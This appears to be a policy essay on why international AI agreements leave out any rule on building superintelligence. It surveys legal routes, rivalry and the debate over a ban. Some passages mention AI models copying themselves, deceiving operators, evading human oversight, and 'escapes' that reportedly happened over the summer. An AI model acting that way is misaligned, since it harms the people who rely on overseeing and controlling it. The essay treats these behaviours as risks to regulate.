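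The Trail case also shows how limited the duty may be. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of serious injury, and nobody has such evidence for a system that has not been built. It also let the smelter keep operating under emission controls. By analogy, a court might order a government to supervise an AI laboratory closely without stopping its work.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to overcome the problem of evidence with the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, the principle holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and applies to the risk of human extinction from AI. It could have three different effects:

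1. It could justify a government that chooses to act. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it protects health. This would help a country that shut unlicensed AI models out of its market and then faced a trade complaint.
2. It could oblige a government to act. In 2011 a chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea held that states must take care even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
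3. It could make the developer prove that its system is safe. Druzin and colleagues concede that this version does not yet have enough international support, and the ICJ declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

Only the third effect would come close to a rule on building superintelligence, but it is the weakest in law. The paper mostly applies it when a company places a product on the market, and by then the system already exists.

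The second effect has better support, but mainly for pollution. Druzin and colleagues cite authorities against their own view, including a legal scholar who confines the principle to the environment and a 2006 trade panel that found no authoritative ruling on its general status. After their article appeared, the ICJ confirmed in its July 2025 opinion on climate change that states have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm. The opinion helps arguments by analogy, but it concerns the environment.

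Another difficulty is that an AI system might cause harm that nobody ordered. Opinio Juris' *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026) argues that the law's core doctrines assume decisions can be traced and conduct can be attributed to someone. This is a serious problem for a claim that a state attacked its neighbour through an AI agent. It is less serious for a claim that a state breached a duty of care, because the complaint would be that the government failed to supervise the laboratory, whatever the agent did afterwards. Compensation would be harder to settle. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that scholars have studied liability for cross-border AI harm much less than how to prevent it.

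### The right to life

Human rights law offers a second route, with courts and committees that already hear complaints. Its duties fall on governments rather than companies, but governments must also protect people from harm by private parties. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) holds that people already have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI, but it finds state responsibility only "in some cases". Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, goes further and argues that human rights count against the legitimacy of superintelligence itself.

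How much a government must do depends on how certain the threat has to be. In a 1998 case about a man British police had failed to protect from a stalker, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person. A danger to everyone at an unknown date would probably fail that test.

Druzin and colleagues rely on looser standards for dangers to the public. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. In a later case against Australia, it considered the effects of rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. But the committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, which weakens the case as support for their argument.

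The European court's cases on dangerous activities are more useful. One concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. The court held that governments must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities. If training a superintelligence is a dangerous activity in this sense, European governments may already have to license it in some form before it starts, even without a new AI treaty.

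But the Istanbul authorities had an expert report describing the methane danger at that particular site, whereas experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would endanger anyone. The court also ruled years after the explosion. A late judgment can improve how other rubbish tips are managed, but it might be no use after people lost control of a superintelligence.

The AI declarations could strengthen such a case indirectly, because a lawyer could use them as evidence that the governments that signed them knew of the danger. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledges the potential for catastrophic harm, and the Paris Call acknowledges the risk of loss of control.

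These arguments are weakest against China and the United States, where they matter most. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries. But neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so Brazil could not simply sue them. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what states owe one another when they allow dangerous AI research, as it did for nuclear weapons and climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it would reduce the uncertainty about these duties.

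General law therefore probably requires governments to look into the risk, supervise laboratories and share information. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the NUS Centre for International Law's summary of an article by the lawyer Jon Truby, draws a similar conclusion from the duties to exercise due diligence, prevent cross-border harm and protect life. Truby wants a UN-backed emergency plan with warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. Such a plan would be valuable, but governments would use it only once a dangerous system existed or was close. None of these duties clearly forbids building superintelligence or assigns the decision to anyone.

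### Mandates and consensus

The organisations' mandates explain the vocabulary of their texts better than they explain the lack of a rule on whether to build superintelligence. The Council of Europe works on human rights and the OECD on economic policy, so their officials wrote about discrimination and investment. But the Council of Europe also banned human cloning, and in 2021 its own committee proposed rules on "if and on what conditions" organisations may develop dangerous AI. Mandates do not explain the omission by the G7, the summits and the General Assembly, where governments can discuss nearly anything.

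Consensus drafting explains more of the silence, because a negotiator who needs every delegation's agreement has good reason to leave out a subject that one important delegation dislikes. This probably also accounts for the dull wording of the New Delhi declaration and for the phrase "as appropriate" found in many of the texts.

However, consensus can remove a proposal only if somebody makes it. The documented disputes over the Council of Europe convention were about companies, national security and research, and there is no sign that any government proposed a ban on superintelligence. A government could have proposed one in private, but more likely nobody raised the subject.

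### Whether governments thought it was too early

In 2019, when the OECD adopted its principles, most governments would have considered superintelligence too remote for an international text. The idea was already familiar. Bostrom's book had been out for five years, and in 2016 two Canadian lawyers, Castel and Castel, had published *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, an article on whether international law had a role to play. They noted that most other articles on the subject dealt with autonomous weapons. Governments already had a forum in Geneva for discussing those weapons, but they had none for superintelligence.

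Governments had already heard warnings of an AI catastrophe by the time the convention was adopted in May 2024. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In September 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. António Guterres spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos the following January. Governments chose to study these warnings, as at Bletchley, or left them to other forums.

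They may still have disagreed about how soon the danger would come, as forecasters do in 2026. Difficulty with definitions was another reason to wait, but AI is also hard to define, and that did not stop the convention's negotiators. Governments usually find a workable, if imperfect, definition when they want a rule badly enough.

### Rivalry

Companies hope to earn a great deal from more capable AI, and governments hope to gain power. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes a July remark by President Trump: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Someone who believes this will see a pause as surrender unless the other side pauses too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and sees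 little sign of an arms control agreement.

Governments outside the race have mixed motives too. At the General Assembly in September, Macron invited other countries to pool money and computing power and build a leading open-source model together, so that none of them would be a vassal of the great powers. 정 (2026) calls this a "third way" in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, a Korean report on the debate. Macron wants stronger controls on AI, but he also wants France to help build it. A rule that froze AI abilities at their present level would leave France permanently behind, so it is unsurprising that his Paris Call includes a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI.

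Rivalry between states fits the record well as an explanation for the silence. At Seoul, ministers used the word "committed" for promoting AI and much softer verbs for limiting it. But rivals can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were rivals, once both had concluded that an unrestricted race was worse than agreeing to limits. Guterres made this comparison in September and asked for the same approach to AI.

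### President Trump's speech to the UN

Trump spoke in the General Assembly's general debate on 22 September 2026, the day after the Call for Control appeared. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he was "not going to stifle growth" of something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the United States would keep its lead safely and responsibly and would watch AI through the Department of Justice. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change, which he has long dismissed.

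The reference to the Department of Justice is the most revealing part, because prosecutors enforce existing laws, usually after someone has broken them. They could charge a company whose AI agents hacked a hospital, but they have no general power to refuse permission for a training run. Trump did not discuss whether anyone should build AI that far exceeds human ability, and his new name for all AI makes the speech harder to interpret on that point. But he set no upper limit on the growth he promised not to stifle.

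The companies Trump was defending did not fully share his view. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasts his speech with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's plans to go to the UN and ask for oversight. Guterres, who had spoken earlier that day, wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them.

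American opposition makes a global rule very unlikely while it lasts, but it can't explain why the older texts lack one. The United States backed the OECD principles in Trump's first term and joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations under President Biden, and none of these texts set a rule on building superintelligence. American opposition also can't fully explain the Call for Control. The twenty countries behind it could have called for a ban or for licences before training without American consent. Instead, they asked UN members to "explore" an institution, perhaps because they hoped the United States would one day join, or because they did not agree among themselves.

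The most likely explanation for the silence changes over time. In 2019 superintelligence was not on the agenda. In 2023 and 2024 governments knew about the danger but thought they had time to study it. Since 2025, rivalry and American opposition have probably mattered most.

### In defence of leaving superintelligence out

Silence can also be deliberate and sensible. General rules tend to last longer than rules about a particular technology. A clause about superintelligence drafted in 2019 might have described a kind of machine that nobody now expects to build. The Council of Europe wrote the convention's principles "at a high level of generality" so that parties could apply them flexibly, and they apply to a chatbot from 2024 and to whatever replaces it.

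Dangerous behaviour is also easier to regulate than ability. An evaluator can test whether a model copies itself or deceives its operators, but no accepted test shows that a model exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A system could also be very capable without doing anything dangerous. On this view, the Seoul ministers were right to describe models by whether they evade human oversight rather than by how intelligent they are.

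The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote at length, sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He considers the benefits of AI certain and the danger speculative, so he would wait until regulators know more. Others add that precaution can be a pretext for protecting domestic companies from foreign competition.

Finally, a ban may be impossible to verify. Castel and Castel raised this problem for autonomous weapons. They feared that almost any engineer with a personal computer could work on them in secret for a government, and that states that cheated would gain a decisive advantage over those that complied. They also doubted that all states would ever agree to a ban. If superintelligence poses the same problems, a ban would mainly restrain the countries that keep their promises.

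### The critics' reply

Critics answer that waiting is itself a decision, because companies continue to build. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on limits by the end of 2026, before the chance for "meaningful intervention" closes. It says the limits should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Less than a month before that deadline, governments have produced two calls and a number of promises, none of which has such mechanisms. The red lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would build on existing frameworks and company commitments rather than require a wholly new system. It does not specify that superintelligence should be a red line.

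Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) that a ban is the only solution because no known method would keep people in control of systems much more capable than they are. Even if one scientist found a method, he says, another company could still rush ahead without it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate a treaty, whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

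His case for verification rests on the size of the industry. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

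This is a good answer to the objection about an engineer with a personal computer, at least for now. But a satellite image shows only that a data centre exists, not whether it is training a superintelligence or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would also have to check how the chips are used, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, makes such checks central. Miotti himself expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years. If he is right, the objection about verification is weak today but will grow stronger, which is a reason to decide soon. Countries can agree to a ban without inspectors, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet programme shows the risk that a country will secretly break it.

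The argument about behaviour has a weakness too, because evaluators can test a model only after someone has trained it. Regulators could avoid this problem by limiting what developers do, such as how much computation they use or how far they let AI design the next AI. Neither limit requires measuring intelligence, so drafters who dislike rules about ability could still write a rule about building AI.

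Druzin and colleagues quote what small island states told climate negotiators in 1991, when the science was less settled: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also note that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. McGinnis's argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone than against broad limits on AI, because the benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers, and people would keep the benefits of other AI. His argument is somewhat stronger if a workable ban has to cover AI well below superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues think.

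Miotti is least convincing on politics. He argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own government. That is true only if the builders would lose control, and a government that expects to keep control will disagree. He also cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. It has helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, but the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would also have to bind the countries leading in AI.

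The argument became more urgent after the summer's escapes. In September, Miotti told governments not to wait for another warning shot in a Time article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, made a broader appeal in the same magazine. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point out that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

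### How the existing documents could take up the question

Governments could build on the existing documents by changing the convention or the OECD recommendation, or by giving the institution proposed in the Call for Control the power to decide whether to build superintelligence.

| Route | Who must agree | Who would have to comply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the convention | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and every party | Every party | A single refusal blocks it |
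| Protocol to the convention | The Committee of Ministers, then each state that joins | States that join | The leading countries could stay out |
| Revised OECD recommendation | OECD members, though a member may abstain | Nobody, in law | The United States could block it, and China is not a member |
| New institution | The General Assembly, or a group of founding states | Depends on the founding text | Nobody has defined its powers |

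A very short amendment adding "development" to Article 16(4) would restore what the negotiators took out, but a real rule would need stronger wording than a duty to assess, and a change to the research exemption. Under Article 28, any party can propose an amendment. The Conference of the Parties gives its opinion, the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text, and the amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. Amending the convention would be easiest while it has few parties, but it first has to enter into force.

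A protocol is a separate treaty attached to an earlier one. It binds only the states that join it, so an unwilling party could stay out without stopping the others. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Governments can also produce a protocol quickly when they want to. The cloning protocol opened for signature nine months after its parent convention.

A protocol could ban companies and civilian agencies from building superintelligence, but it could hardly ban armies from doing so, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence. If France and Britain joined, the ban would apply to Mistral AI in Paris and Google DeepMind in London, though Google could move the work to California. A European protocol by itself would therefore do little to stop superintelligence, but it would show that governments can agree on a definition and a rule, which others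 could copy.

The OECD could act fastest, by adding a sentence to Principle 1.4 stating that nobody should train a system without first showing that people will be able to override it. OECD recommendations need the agreement of all members, but the organisation's founding treaty lets a member abstain without blocking the others. The United States would therefore have to abstain rather than support the change. The sentence would not be binding, and it would not cover China at first. But countries outside the OECD do sometimes accept its wording, as China did when it endorsed the G20 text in 2019.

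The institution in the Call for Control could do the most, because it might eventually include both the United States and China. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could create it by resolution, but governments would need a founding treaty to give it binding powers. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957 with both superpowers as members, but AI negotiators might not have that long.

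The twenty countries behind the Call could also begin without the great powers. They could agree on a capability threshold, require a licence before anyone trains a system expected to cross it, and bar unlicensed models from their markets. To do this, they would need to give the institution the power to refuse permission before training begins, a power the Call does not mention.
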